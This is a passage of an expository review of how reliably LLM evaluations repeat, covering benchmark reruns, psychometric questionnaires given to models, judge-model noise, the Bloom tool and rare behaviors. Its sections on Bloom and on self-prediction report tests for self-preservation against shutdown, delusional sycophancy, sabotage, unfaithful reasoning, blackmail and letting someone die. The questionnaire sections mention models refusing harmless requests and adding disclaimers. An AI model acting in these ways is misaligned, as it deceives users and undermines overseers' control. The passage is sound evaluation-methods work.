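Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, asked how many times a small research team needs to run a benchmark. They tested eight models released between May 2024 and July 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-4. The benchmark, AI4Math, has 105 problems, with 14 to 16 in each of seven areas of mathematics. They gave each model the problems in English and in Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They ran each of these four conditions three times at a temperature of 0.7 and graded every answer by hand.

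Grok-4 scored highest at 79.7%, followed by o3-mini at 77.5% and Claude Opus 4 at 63.8%. Across three runs, the GPT-4 models changed their answer on about 35% of problems and Grok-4 on about 10%. Dividing these rates by 1.5 gives the rates of change between two runs, roughly 23% and 7%.

The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.86. Each measures how consistently repeated runs distinguish between problems, for one model in one condition, so they don't show how well the test distinguishes between models. They can be used to check the flip rates, however. For right-or-wrong results, the share of problems that change within three runs is $3\bar p(1-\bar p)(1-\text{ICC})$, where $\bar p$ is the mean accuracy. At an ICC of 0.48, that share can't exceed 39%. The paper says in one place that GPT-4o mini, the least reliable model, flipped on roughly half the problems, which is possible only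 if the count includes switches from one wrong answer to another.

The main result is that 10 of the 12 single-run rankings, from three runs in each of four conditions, put at least one pair of models in a different order from the combined result of all three runs. This is a strict criterion, because eight models form 28 pairs and one swap is enough to fail. However, the combined result includes the run being tested, which makes agreement more likely. The single-run rankings would probably have agreed less often with the combined result of three fresh runs.

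The overlap matters more for the paper's practical advice. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues report that two runs remove about 83% of the inversions, and they recommend two as a default. But the reference is the average of three runs, so a two-run average shares two runs with it, and a three-run average agrees with it by definition. The standard formulas suggest a much smaller benefit. If a single run has a standard deviation of 2.9 points and the true gap between Grok-4 and o3-mini is 2.2 points, the two models would be in the wrong order 30% of the time after one run, 22% after two and 18% after three.

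That 2.9 comes from the paper's own figures, which also contradict its claim that the error falls roughly with the square root of the number of runs. The paper gives the standard error as 0.0288 for one run, 0.0285 for two and 0.0273 for three, a fall of 5%. Averaging three independent runs should cut run noise by 42%, to 0.0166.

The three figures are most likely standard deviations of single runs, which don't shrink as runs are added. A standard deviation of 0.0288 on 105 problems implies that results change within three runs on about 26% of problems, which is between the 10% and 35% reported. If the figures are single-run standard deviations, the paper's conclusion that repetition hardly reduces the error is wrong, at least for accuracy on these 105 problems.

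Statistical significance was more stable than rank. When the researchers compared the other models with Grok-4, using three runs instead of one didn't change which differences were significant, because most of the gaps were very large. Only o3-mini was statistically indistinguishable from Grok-4. The rank inversions therefore give little reason to doubt that Grok-4 beat most of the other models, though they are a strong reason not to treat a one-place difference in rank as meaningful.

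Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether some language models were especially strong in particular areas. They fitted one statistical model in which the effect of each area is the same for all the language models, and another in which it can differ between them. They compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters. The simpler model's BIC was better by 163 points, so the study doesn't support claims such as "Grok-4 is relatively stronger in geometry."

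It doesn't rule them out either. The more complex version has 42 extra parameters, and with about 10,000 graded answers the BIC penalty for them is around 387 points. BIC favors the simpler version by only 163, so the extra parameters improved the fit by about 224, when chance alone would give about 42. Something in the data therefore differs between models and areas. It may only be that a few problems suit particular models, since neither version includes model-by-item variance and each problem was repeated 12 times per model. With about 15 problems per area, telling the two explanations apart would require a fresh set of problems.

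## Retesting personality and value questionnaires

Questionnaires about personality and values have no right answers, so a retest compares ratings instead of passes and failures. A typical item is a short statement, such as "Is talkative", which the model rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The score for a trait is the average of its item ratings. The Big Five Inventory measures five personality traits with 44 items, or about nine per trait.

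### How a model takes a questionnaire

Testers can give each item in a fresh conversation or ask all the items in one. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* gives one set of instructions and then presents the items in their original order. If the model can see its earlier answers, they may influence the later ones. If they do, errors on different items are no longer independent, so averaging over items removes less noise. The order of the items can't affect the answers when each item is given in a fresh conversation.

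Most questionnaires word some items in the opposite direction, such as "Tends to be quiet" on an extraversion scale. If answers run from 1 to 5, the tester reverses the answers to these items by subtracting them from 6. A model that answers 4 to both "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet" gets a 4 and a 2, for an average of 3, so a habit of agreeing with everything cancels out.

Indiscriminate agreement can still make a scale internally inconsistent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gave the Big Five Inventory to 25 models. Cronbach's alpha for extraversion was 0.17 with all the items and 0.93 without the reverse-worded ones. Models that agreed more strongly with the statements about being outgoing did not reliably disagree more with the statements about being reserved. Dropping the reverse-worded items raises alpha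 but also removes the protection against indiscriminate agreement.

Scoring mistakes are another problem that a retest can't detect, because they repeat exactly. In an earlier version of his study, Contreras failed to reverse-score some items when he compared questionnaire scores with behavior. The resulting scores for one trait, cautiousness, correlated at −0.42 with the correct ones.

### Thirty runs of 25 models

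Earlier studies found that models' descriptions of themselves don't match their behavior, but those studies used questionnaires written for people. Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements to rate and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. Models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times at temperature 1.0, each time in a fresh conversation.

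He then used factor analysis to find groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together, and kept 100 of the statements in five groups, or factors. The factors are Responsiveness (adapting to the user), Deference (withholding judgment), Guardedness (caution), Boldness (originality and confidence), and Verbosity (unrequested additions).

The study reports a "cross-run stability" of at least 0.965 for all five factors. This is the correlation, across the 25 models, between a factor's average score on runs 1 to 15 and its average on runs 16 to 30. Applying the formula for averaging runs in reverse to this correlation gives the reliability of a single run.

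| Factor | Items | Answers in each 15-run average | Correlation between the averages | Implied reliability of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | 435 | 0.991 | 0.88 |
| Deference | 26 | 390 | 0.965 | 0.65 |
| Guardedness | 16 | 240 | 0.975 | 0.72 |
| Boldness | 10 | 150 | 0.992 | 0.89 |
| Verbosity | 19 | 285 | 0.994 | 0.92 |

The last column shows the reliability to expect when the questionnaire is given once. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 25 models. The 95% interval for Deference, for example, runs from about 0.44 to 0.81. The models also differ least on Deference, with a standard deviation between models of 0.32 points, compared with 0.66 for Responsiveness, and this restricted range lowers its coefficient.

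Contreras doesn't report how well single items repeat, but his appendix gives Cronbach's alpha within each model, treating the model's 30 runs as if they were 30 people. Nearly all of these values are close to zero or negative. He takes this as a sign that the models are highly deterministic, but a better explanation is that the errors are independent. Each item had its own conversation and "run 7" is only a label, so a model that rates one item higher than usual on run 7 has no tendency to rate the others higher too. This independence also makes the averages so stable.

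Comparisons between human and model retests call for caution, because a person's mood, circumstances and even traits can change between sessions, while a rerun of a model varies only the random draw of tokens. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), which reran 500 simulated respondents, avoids the term "test-retest reliability" for this reason. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) does compare models with people. It had models answer a survey in the roles of 30 respondents, 20 times each, and found intraclass correlations from 0.52 to 0.93 across 31 models. Because 23 of the models reached the published human figure of 0.78, the paper concludes that most models are at least as reliable as a real respondent surveyed twice.

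### The same questions in 250 orders

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They used their testing framework, PERSIST, to collect over two million responses from 29 models, 23 of which were in the main experiments. The models answered the Big Five Inventory and a 27-item test of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers asked the items one by one in a single conversation, at temperature 0, and repeated this with 250 random item orders.

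Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points. An item that gets a 4 in 90% of the orders and a 5 in the rest has a standard deviation of 0.3, and two random orders would give it different ratings 18% of the time. The researchers note that some of the improvement with size may be a ceiling effect, because larger models also gave more extreme ratings, which leave less room to vary.

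Asking models to reason before answering generally made their answers less consistent. The researchers tested both conditions at a temperature of 0.6, so the results include ordinary sampling noise. Reasoning usually raised the probability that models assigned to their final rating, even though that rating varied more between runs. This makes sense if a model writes a different argument each time and then gives the rating that follows from it. A high probability for the final token is therefore poor evidence that a rating will repeat.

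Tosato and colleagues tested the effect of conversation history by using 100 paraphrases of each item rather than reordering the items, because order has no effect when each item is asked on its own. Keeping the history made answers much more variable in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones (both p < 0.001). The test they used can't produce such a small p-value from only four models, so it must have counted individual questions rather than models, which makes the result for large models less certain than it looks.

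Rewriting the items to suit language models also left variability about the same. For example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects".

These results are compatible with the near-perfect stability in the 25-model study. Contreras repeated identical items in separate conversations and correlated averages of at least 150 answers, whereas Tosato and colleagues changed the order or wording and measured the spread of single answers. Single answers in Contreras's study were probably quite noisy too. Boldness scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points across models, and with a correlation of 0.992, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 points for one answer. Averaging 150 answers reduces this to less than 0.06 points, much smaller than the differences between models. The repeated items in the study by Plisiecki and colleagues showed the same contrast between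 single answers and averages.

The same calculation for Deference gives about 1.2 points for one answer, which is hardly possible when every model's average score is between 1 and 2. Something besides independent noise probably lowered the Deference correlation, so the single-run figure of 0.65 may be too low.

When the items share a conversation and their order is fixed, any effect of that order is the same on every run, so it counts as stable variance and raises the retest coefficient. Randomizing the order separately for each run turns this effect into noise, which averaging can reduce. Strictly speaking, this is no longer a retest, but it gives a better estimate of how the score would vary in use.

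Tosato and colleagues' data don't support their broad conclusion that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behavior. They measured questionnaire answers rather than behavior, and they showed that the answers depend on context, not that they are random.

### Reversing the answer options

A smaller change to the prompt can have a larger effect. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism (22 items), racism (8 items) and moral values (30 items). They put each item in a separate prompt and ran every prompt with five seeds at the model's default temperature. Then they reversed the order of the answer options, for example putting "strongly disagree" first instead of "strongly agree", and counted how many answers kept their meaning.

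The share ranged from 0% to 91%. It reflects both the effect of option order and run-to-run noise, and the study doesn't report how often answers change when the prompt stays the same. However, the study also tests a change that should have almost no effect, replacing the colon in "Your answer:" with a question mark. Comparing the results of the two changes separates models that are sensitive to option order from models that are just noisy.

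| Model | Test | Same answer after punctuation change | Same answer after reversing the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Racism | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Sexism | 98% | 19% |
| Mistral-Large 123B | Racism | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Morality | 71% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Racism | 64% | 70% |

Gemma 3 1B would look perfectly reliable in an ordinary retest of the racism items, but reversing the options changed every answer. It was probably responding to the position or number of an option rather than to the statement. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about a third of its answers whether or not the options were reversed, so there is no sign that option order caused the changes. Someone who saw only the 70% agreement with reversed options would wrongly blame option order.

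Jung and colleagues also rephrased the items and compared the models with 144 people who answered both versions. Most models were about as consistent as the people. The human comparison is useful because rewording can slightly change what a statement means, and people's answers shift too.

### How unreliability limits a correlation

People usually give a model a questionnaire because they want to know how it will behave. Testing this means correlating questionnaire scores with a measure of behavior, and noise in either one weakens the correlation. Errors make both sets of scores more spread out. But if they are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

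$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Even if the true scores correlate perfectly, the expected correlation between the observed scores can't exceed $\sqrt{\rho_x\rho_y}$. Dividing by this limit is the same correction for noise that was used for subscales. Psychologists call the weakening attenuation.

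Contreras sent each of 20 everyday messages, such as a question about when the Roman Empire fell, to each model five times. He had 151 people rate 300 of the 2,500 responses on the five factors. Raters agreed only modestly about individual responses, and even the average of a response's ratings had an intraclass correlation of only 0.18 to 0.43. Each model's overall score was more reliable, at 0.31 to 0.62, because it drew on a median of 37 ratings.

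| Factor | Reliability of human ratings | Highest expected correlation | Observed correlation | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.31 | 0.55 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The observed correlations average 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings can't explain an average that low. The clearest case is Guardedness, where the human ratings were most reliable and correlated at 0.63 with ratings by a panel of three language models. Observers could tell which models were more cautious, but the models' descriptions of themselves didn't predict this.

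Verbosity may be an exception, but its corrected correlation of 0.71 is very uncertain. The observed correlation has an interval from −0.18 to 0.70, and dividing both ends by 0.56 gives −0.32 to 1.25, which rules out only values below −0.32. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote.

More runs of the questionnaire would hardly help, because its scores are already very stable. For Verbosity, even a perfectly reliable questionnaire would leave the limit on the observed correlation with human ratings at 0.56. Four times as many human ratings would raise their reliability from 0.31 to about 0.64 by the Spearman–Brown formula, and the limit to about 0.80. With 25 models, though, the estimate of the correlation would still be imprecise. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

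### Stable scores that don't predict behavior

Contreras argues that the mismatch can't be due to borrowed human vocabulary, since his items describe what language models do. But given his scoring key, it may come from a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content. Agreeing with an item always raises the score for Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity, and always lowers it for Responsiveness and Deference. For example, a model raises its Boldness score both by agreeing that it speaks plainly without qualification and by agreeing that it reminds users that individual situations differ.

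Because no items are reverse-scored, a general tendency to agree would affect all five scores. The three strongest correlations between the factor scores have the signs this tendency would produce, though that doesn't prove the scores mainly measure it. A stable tendency to agree would make the scores highly reliable but would still predict little about behavior.

The scenario items covered the same 12 topics as the statements, but the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Two questionnaires meant to measure the same thing should agree better than that before anyone uses either to predict behavior.

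Checking a questionnaire against another model's ratings can also mislead. Self-reported Responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model panel's ratings but at 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), without correcting for the five factors tested. If the difference is real, a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like may affect both how models describe themselves and how they judge other models.

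Jung and colleagues compared their tests with models' behavior on specific tasks. For sexism, models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotyped words. For racism, models recommended neighborhoods to Black and white users. For morality, models gave advice on dilemmas. Test scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behavior. Where the correlation was negative, as in some of the sexism and racism comparisons, models with lower test scores tended to behave worse. The tests did correlate with each other roughly as they do in people (0.47 between sexism and racism, for example), so agreement between questionnaires doesn't show that they predict behavior.

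Variation in behavior between runs doesn't explain this result either. The published means and standard deviations over five seeds give the five-run averages a retest reliability of about 0.83 for the letters and 0.99 for the neighborhoods. With a perfectly reliable questionnaire, the correlation between questionnaire and behavior could therefore reach 0.91 for the letters and nearly 1 for the neighborhoods. But these figures cover only repeated runs of the same prompts. All the letters were for someone called Kelly or Joseph, and other names or tasks might rank the models differently.

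Model size may explain part of the negative correlation for racism. Within model families, Jung and colleagues saw a trend for larger models to score lower on the racism test but favor white users more in their recommendations. Gemma 3 1B showed almost no difference between Black and white users, possibly because a model that small makes little use of the information about race. It also changed every answer on the racism test when the options were reversed, so its score there is weak evidence of its attitudes.

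## Retesting behavior scored by another model

Questionnaire scores come directly from a model's own ratings, but scores for behavior usually depend on a second model, the judge. A tester writes a scenario, such as a user who believes he communicates telepathically with his pet. The tested model responds, and the judge rates the response for sycophancy. When the test is repeated, the score can change because the model responds differently or because the judge rates the same response differently. Variation in the responses is a property of the model that users will also encounter, while variation in the judge's ratings of the same response is measurement error.

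### Separating response noise from judge noise

To measure both, a tester collects several responses to each scenario and has the judge score each one several times. In this invented example, a model responds four times to one scenario, and the judge scores each response three times on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Response | Judge's scores | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
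| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 6, 6, 9 | 7 | 3 |

The judge noise is the average of the last column, a variance of 1. The four response averages have a variance of 2.67, but each is an average of only three scores, so a third of the judge noise remains in them. Subtracting it leaves 2.33 for response noise:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{response}} = \operatorname{Var}(\text{response averages}) - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{K}$$

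Here $K$ is the number of times the judge scores each response. In a full test, the tester makes both estimates for every scenario and averages them.

A complete rerun, with one new response and one new judgment, has a variance of 3.33 and a typical error of 1.8 points. Rescoring saved responses, as in the companion and counseling studies described earlier, would measure only the judge's error of 1 point. Collecting new responses and judging each one once, as in the refusal test, measures the total error but can't separate the judge's part from the part due to varying responses.

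With $n$ scenarios and $m$ responses to each, the retest variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{nm} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{nmK}$$

Averaging over more responses reduces the variance from both the responses and the judge, while judging the same response again reduces only the variance from the judge. With four judgments for one scenario, the variance of the average score is 0.83 if four responses are judged once each and 2.58 if one response is judged four times.

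*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) estimated similar quantities on MT-Bench, which is scored from 1 to 10. Five models each answered 80 questions ten times, and the same five models judged every response. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the response variance was 0.27 and the remaining noise was 1.49. Each judge scored each response only once, so the 1.49 also includes stable disagreements between judges about particular questions, and pure judge noise must be smaller.

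Even if all of the 1.49 were judge noise, a rerun with one response per question and the same judge would move Qwen's average by only about 0.15 points. Differences between judges were far larger. A single judge's average for Qwen was typically 0.97 points away from the average of all five judges, and adding questions would not reduce that gap. The gap also doesn't cancel when two models are compared. With Qwen as judge, Qwen and Gemini 3 Flash both averaged 8.02, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge they averaged 5.99 and 8.68.

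The estimated response variance was zero for Gemini and Claude. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger models produce more deterministic outputs. A ceiling on the scores could also produce a zero estimate, since Gemini's averages ranged from 8.0 to 9.9 out of 10 and different texts can receive the same high score.

### What a repeated Bloom suite repeats

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool of the same name for building behavioral tests. The tester describes a behavior. A language model then expands the description, writes scenarios, plays each one out with the tested model, and scores the transcripts from 1 to 10 for how strongly they show the behavior. While playing out a scenario, it acts as the user and makes up the results of any tool calls, adapting to what the tested model does. Each playthrough is called a rollout.

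The researchers tested 16 models for four behaviors, including delusional sycophancy (encouraging a user's delusions) and self-preservation (resisting shutdown or replacement). They generated three suites of 100 rollouts for each model and behavior, and used Claude Opus 4.1 as the evaluator at every stage. They mainly report the elicitation rate, the share of rollouts that score at least 7. The error bars show the standard deviation across the three suites.

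Bloom produces different scenarios on each run, as Anthropic explains in its announcement of the tool, so those bars include item-sampling noise as well as retest noise. Suppose half of all possible scenarios always bring out a behavior and the other half never do. Retests on the same 100 scenarios would all give the same rate, but the rates from new random sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

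Small bars suggest that retest noise is small too, because it is only one part of the variation they measure. Large bars don't show which part is responsible. The estimate is also rough with only three suites. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the observed one.

Bloom can reuse exact prompts in single-turn tests, which makes a strict retest possible. In longer conversations, a tester can reuse the scenario, but the simulated user's messages will still vary. Gupta and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each and found that scores varied most in scenarios with averages near the middle of the scale. The limits of the scale explain part of this pattern, as they do for pass/fail items. On a scale from 1 to 10, the standard deviation can be as high as 4.5 when scores average 5.5, but only about 2.1 when they average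 9.5.

Gupta and colleagues also had several judge models score the same transcripts five times. Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed their scores. GPT-5's scores varied much more, particularly on self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning. This helped explain why self-preservation suites had earlier varied unusually widely with GPT-5 as the evaluator and Grok-4 as the tested model. The researchers attribute that variation partly to GPT-5's judging and partly to longer conversations.

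### Scores near the threshold

In the nested example, the fourth response's scores of 6, 6 and 9 average exactly 7, but two fall below Bloom's threshold and one falls above it. The next table shows how this instability decreases as a transcript's average moves away from the threshold. The table assumes that a judge's scores for one transcript are normally distributed around a long-run average with a standard deviation of 1 point, and it ignores rounding to whole numbers.

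| Long-run average score | Chance of scoring at least 7 | Two judgments fall on different sides |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 5.5 | 7% | 12% |
| 6.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 8.5 | 93% | 12% |

Judge noise can also bias the rate. Suppose 90 transcripts have a long-run average score of 5.5 and 10 have one of 8.5. Noise would raise the expected elicitation rate from 10% to 15%, because it wrongly lifts about six of the 90 over the threshold and drops fewer than one of the 10 below it. The excess is about the same on every run, so a retest doesn't reveal it. Averaging four scores per transcript before applying the threshold brings the expected rate back to 10%.

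Two judges with the same long-run averages can therefore report different rates because one is noisier. Bloom can also report the average score, which doesn't have this problem. However, a few severe cases and many mild ones can give the same average.

### Fifty judgments of the same pair

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested how much a judge's verdicts vary when the responses stay the same. He took 29 tasks with two fixed responses each, chosen to be close in quality, and asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 50 times which response was better. Both judges ran at a temperature of 1.0. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a task differed from the majority verdict.

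Yagubyan's flip rate measures how often a judgment disagrees with the majority, as in Larsen's refusal test. He concludes from it that about one evaluation in seven would change on a rerun, but that would depend on how often two single judgments disagree. Based on his figures, that happens between 14% and 24% of the time.

He then calculated how many votes were needed to match the majority verdict of all 50. One vote matched it 86.6% of the time, three votes about 90%, and eleven votes 95%. If 13.6% of verdicts had gone against the majority on every task, three votes would have reached 95%. More votes were needed because the disagreement was concentrated in a few tasks with closely split verdicts. On about half of the tasks, only 2.9% of verdicts went against the majority, and three votes were enough. On the rest, 23.6% did, and even 50 votes did not reach 95%.

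Collecting more votes helps little when a judge model is closely split between two responses. If the judge prefers one response 60% of the time, it takes about 65 votes to have a 95% chance that the majority favors that response, and at 50% there is no preference to recover. Reporting the split or calling the pair a tie is more informative.

At a temperature of 0, the minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remainder to technical variation in the API. But he also randomized the order of the two responses between trials, so the prompts weren't identical. A judge that always favors the first response would change its verdict about half the time, even with no run-to-run noise. The minority share for one task reached 50% at a temperature of 0. A cleaner design would repeat trials within each order, then compare the orders.

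The judges also scored every response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The typical error was only 0.6 points, but the intraclass correlations for a single score were 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. This is because nearly all the responses were good, with averages around 9.3, so the range of scores was narrow. The error was also larger than the average gap between the paired responses, which was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so scoring each response only once would often put such a pair in the wrong order.

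### Essays scored by twelve judges

Rescoring student essays also isolates the judge, because the essays don't change between runs. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays three times each at temperature 0.7. The essays follow the format of ENEM, Brazil's secondary school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing its hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data.

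| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays, including their topics | 60.2% | 121 |
| Some judges are stricter than others | 16.7% | 64 |
| Judges disagree about particular essays or topics | 15.4% | 61 |
| The same judge changes its score on a repeat | 7.8% | 43 |

One score from one randomly chosen judge typically differs by 98 points from the score an average judge would give. Unlimited repeats from the same judge would reduce that error only to 88 points, because they wouldn't remove its strictness or its other biases. Yet the judges look reliable on a retest, since nine of the 12 reached a coefficient of 0.80 with a single score and the other three reached it with two.

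Sunkavalli also repeated part of the study at a temperature of 0, with 125 essays, three runs and the 11 judges that were still available. Sampling at 0.7 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge. One judge gave the same scores every time at 0. Lowering the temperature made the judges more consistent but had little effect on how strict they were, with average scores moving by no more than 9 points.

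A judge's strictness matters most when a score has to reach a fixed pass mark. The judges' averages ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 below. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed by the human score but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheaper judges. Correcting Nova Lite's average with 100 human-scored essays cut that share to 10%, but 16% of essays then passed despite failing by the human score. These percentages are approximate because the human scores, which come from online practice platforms, also contain errors.

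Replacing a judge with a newer version can look like a change in the tested model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. Sunkavalli suggests rescoring a fixed set of essays at intervals. A set of 20 would have detected four of the five version changes he studied at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would have taken about 100. The same check works for behavioral tests, with saved transcripts in place of essays. If their scores shift along with those of new transcripts, the judge has changed, whereas a shift in only the new scores comes from a step before scoring.

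Judges can differ even more when they assign labels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that switching the judge model changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points on a classification task, even though the judges were 96.5% accurate on average. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analyzed safety labels from the AILuminate benchmark. Rerunning a single judge would not reveal the 43.8% of the variance that came from differences in the judges' overall strictness, or the 16.7% that came from their disagreements about particular items.

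### Two stability checks that failed

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) describes a preregistered project that made 52,988 requests but never reached its scientific question because its judge models failed two stability checks. The two results, 0.40 within one session and 0.78 a day later, are different measures from different tasks, so the higher second figure does not mean that a correlation improved overnight.

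In the first check, a model estimated the probability that each of four partly shown solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct. The researchers ranked the four solutions by these estimates, then repeated the procedure in the same session at a temperature of 0. The median rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, below the target of 0.90, but the probabilities changed little, by a median of 0.007.

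The rankings changed because the four solutions to a problem usually differed too little to rank reliably. In 84% of the problems, the solutions were all correct or all wrong. The smallest gap between two estimates for the same problem was typically about 0.0000000003, so changes of 0.007 were more than enough to reorder them. Averaging over a reasonable number of calls wouldn't have solved this. In a simulation with 748,000 calls, the median correlation rose only to 0.57.

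In the second check, a judge model ranked ten candidates, and the researchers resent 100 requests unchanged at least 24 hours later. The whole ranking was the same in 78 cases, against a target of 99%. The top candidate was the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs kept their order. A single swap counts as a failure of the whole ranking, so the top-candidate figure is the relevant one for a user who only needs the winner.

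When Zhu and Zhang repeated the requests, the median share of identical rankings was 80.5% on the same day and 80.0% on different days, so the delay didn't cause the disagreements. The medians for four providers ranged from 74% to 88%. Running the model on their own server with batch-invariant routines helped only under light load, and heavy load multiplied the disagreements by 8.4. Thinking Machines Lab had obtained identical outputs with such routines, but the heavy-load result means testers shouldn't assume that installing them is enough without checking under load.

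The two main results rest on 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests, so the evidence is smaller than the total number of requests suggests. The study still gives a good reason to run a pilot before setting a reliability target, because Zhu and Zhang estimate that about 2% of their requests would have been enough to show that neither target could be met.

### Rare behavior

The most serious behaviors are often the rarest, and a retest reveals little about them. If each rollout has a 1% chance of showing a behavior, the rate from 100 rollouts has a standard error of 1 percentage point, as large as the rate itself. About 37% of 100-rollout runs would contain no cases, and 26% would contain two or more. An unchanged model could therefore score 0% on one run and 2% on the next.

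Zero cases in 100 rollouts are compatible with a true rate of up to 3.0%, by the calculation used earlier for items that pass on every run (here, $(1-p)^{100} = 0.05$). With 300 rollouts and no cases, the bound is 1.0%. The calculation assumes that the rollouts are independent. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues had Bloom write ten distinct scenarios and vary them to make 50 in total. Zero cases in 50 independent rollouts give a bound of 5.8%, but if all the variants of a scenario behave alike, there are only ten independent observations, and the bound is 26%.

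If a behavior appears in one of 100 scenarios, every scenario could carry a small risk of it, or that one scenario could reliably trigger it. Another 20 runs of the scenario where it appeared would usually distinguish the two. The extra runs should not count toward the overall rate, because the tester chose the scenario for its result.

Judge errors also matter more when a behavior is rare. If 1% of rollouts show the behavior and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the others, about half of the flagged transcripts are false alarms. Reading every flagged transcript by hand removes the false alarms but doesn't reveal missed cases, so the tester also needs to read a sample of the unflagged ones.

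Agreement between runs is nearly useless as a measure of reliability when the behavior is rare. If a scenario has a 1% chance of producing the behavior, two runs give the same result 98% of the time, almost always because the behavior appears in neither. If no model shows the behavior on any run, the variance between models and the variance within them are both zero. The intraclass correlation is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so reporting it as either 0 or 1 would be wrong.

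Some of Bloom's results are close to this floor. In Anthropic's published figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.00 for both delusional sycophancy and sabotage, and Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were close to that. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate for sycophancy was 0.88. As with a ceiling, a high coefficient across all 16 models would not be evidence about the order of the three Claude models.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) examined whether models can predict their own behavior, using nine behavioral tests and 12 model configurations. Each test measured how often a model showed a behavior under several conditions, such as different kinds of pressure. The researchers then correlated the model's predictions with those rates, which is informative only if the rates differ between conditions by more than noise.

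They therefore estimated the reliability of the rates for each of the 108 combinations of test and model. They simulated pairs of repeated measurements from the observed rates and the number of samples, then checked how well each pair agreed. They dropped any combination with a reliability below 0.5, where error accounts for more of the variation than real differences do. The simulation starts from observed rates, which contain noise, so it can overstate reliability in the noisiest cases. Running the tests a second time would be a stronger check.

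Fifteen combinations dropped out. In six, too much of the variation in rates was noise, though more samples could make these combinations usable. In the other nine, the model never showed the behavior under any test condition, so the correlation was undefined.

Five of the nine come from a test of blackmail, leaking secrets and letting someone die, with 20 samples in each of 24 conditions. For a model with no cases in all 480 samples, the upper bound on its average rate is about 0.6%. The bound for any single condition is much looser, at 14%, because it rests on only 20 samples.

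Leaving these combinations out is right for a study of correlations. But eight of the nine involve the newest and most capable models in the set, so the remaining results on those tests mainly describe models that misbehave at least occasionally.

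## Planning the numbers of items and repeats, and reporting the result

A small pilot can reveal most of these problems before a tester pays for the full study. In generalizability theory, the tester estimates the variance components from the pilot, then uses them to predict how reliable other designs would be. The second step, called a decision study, needs no new data.

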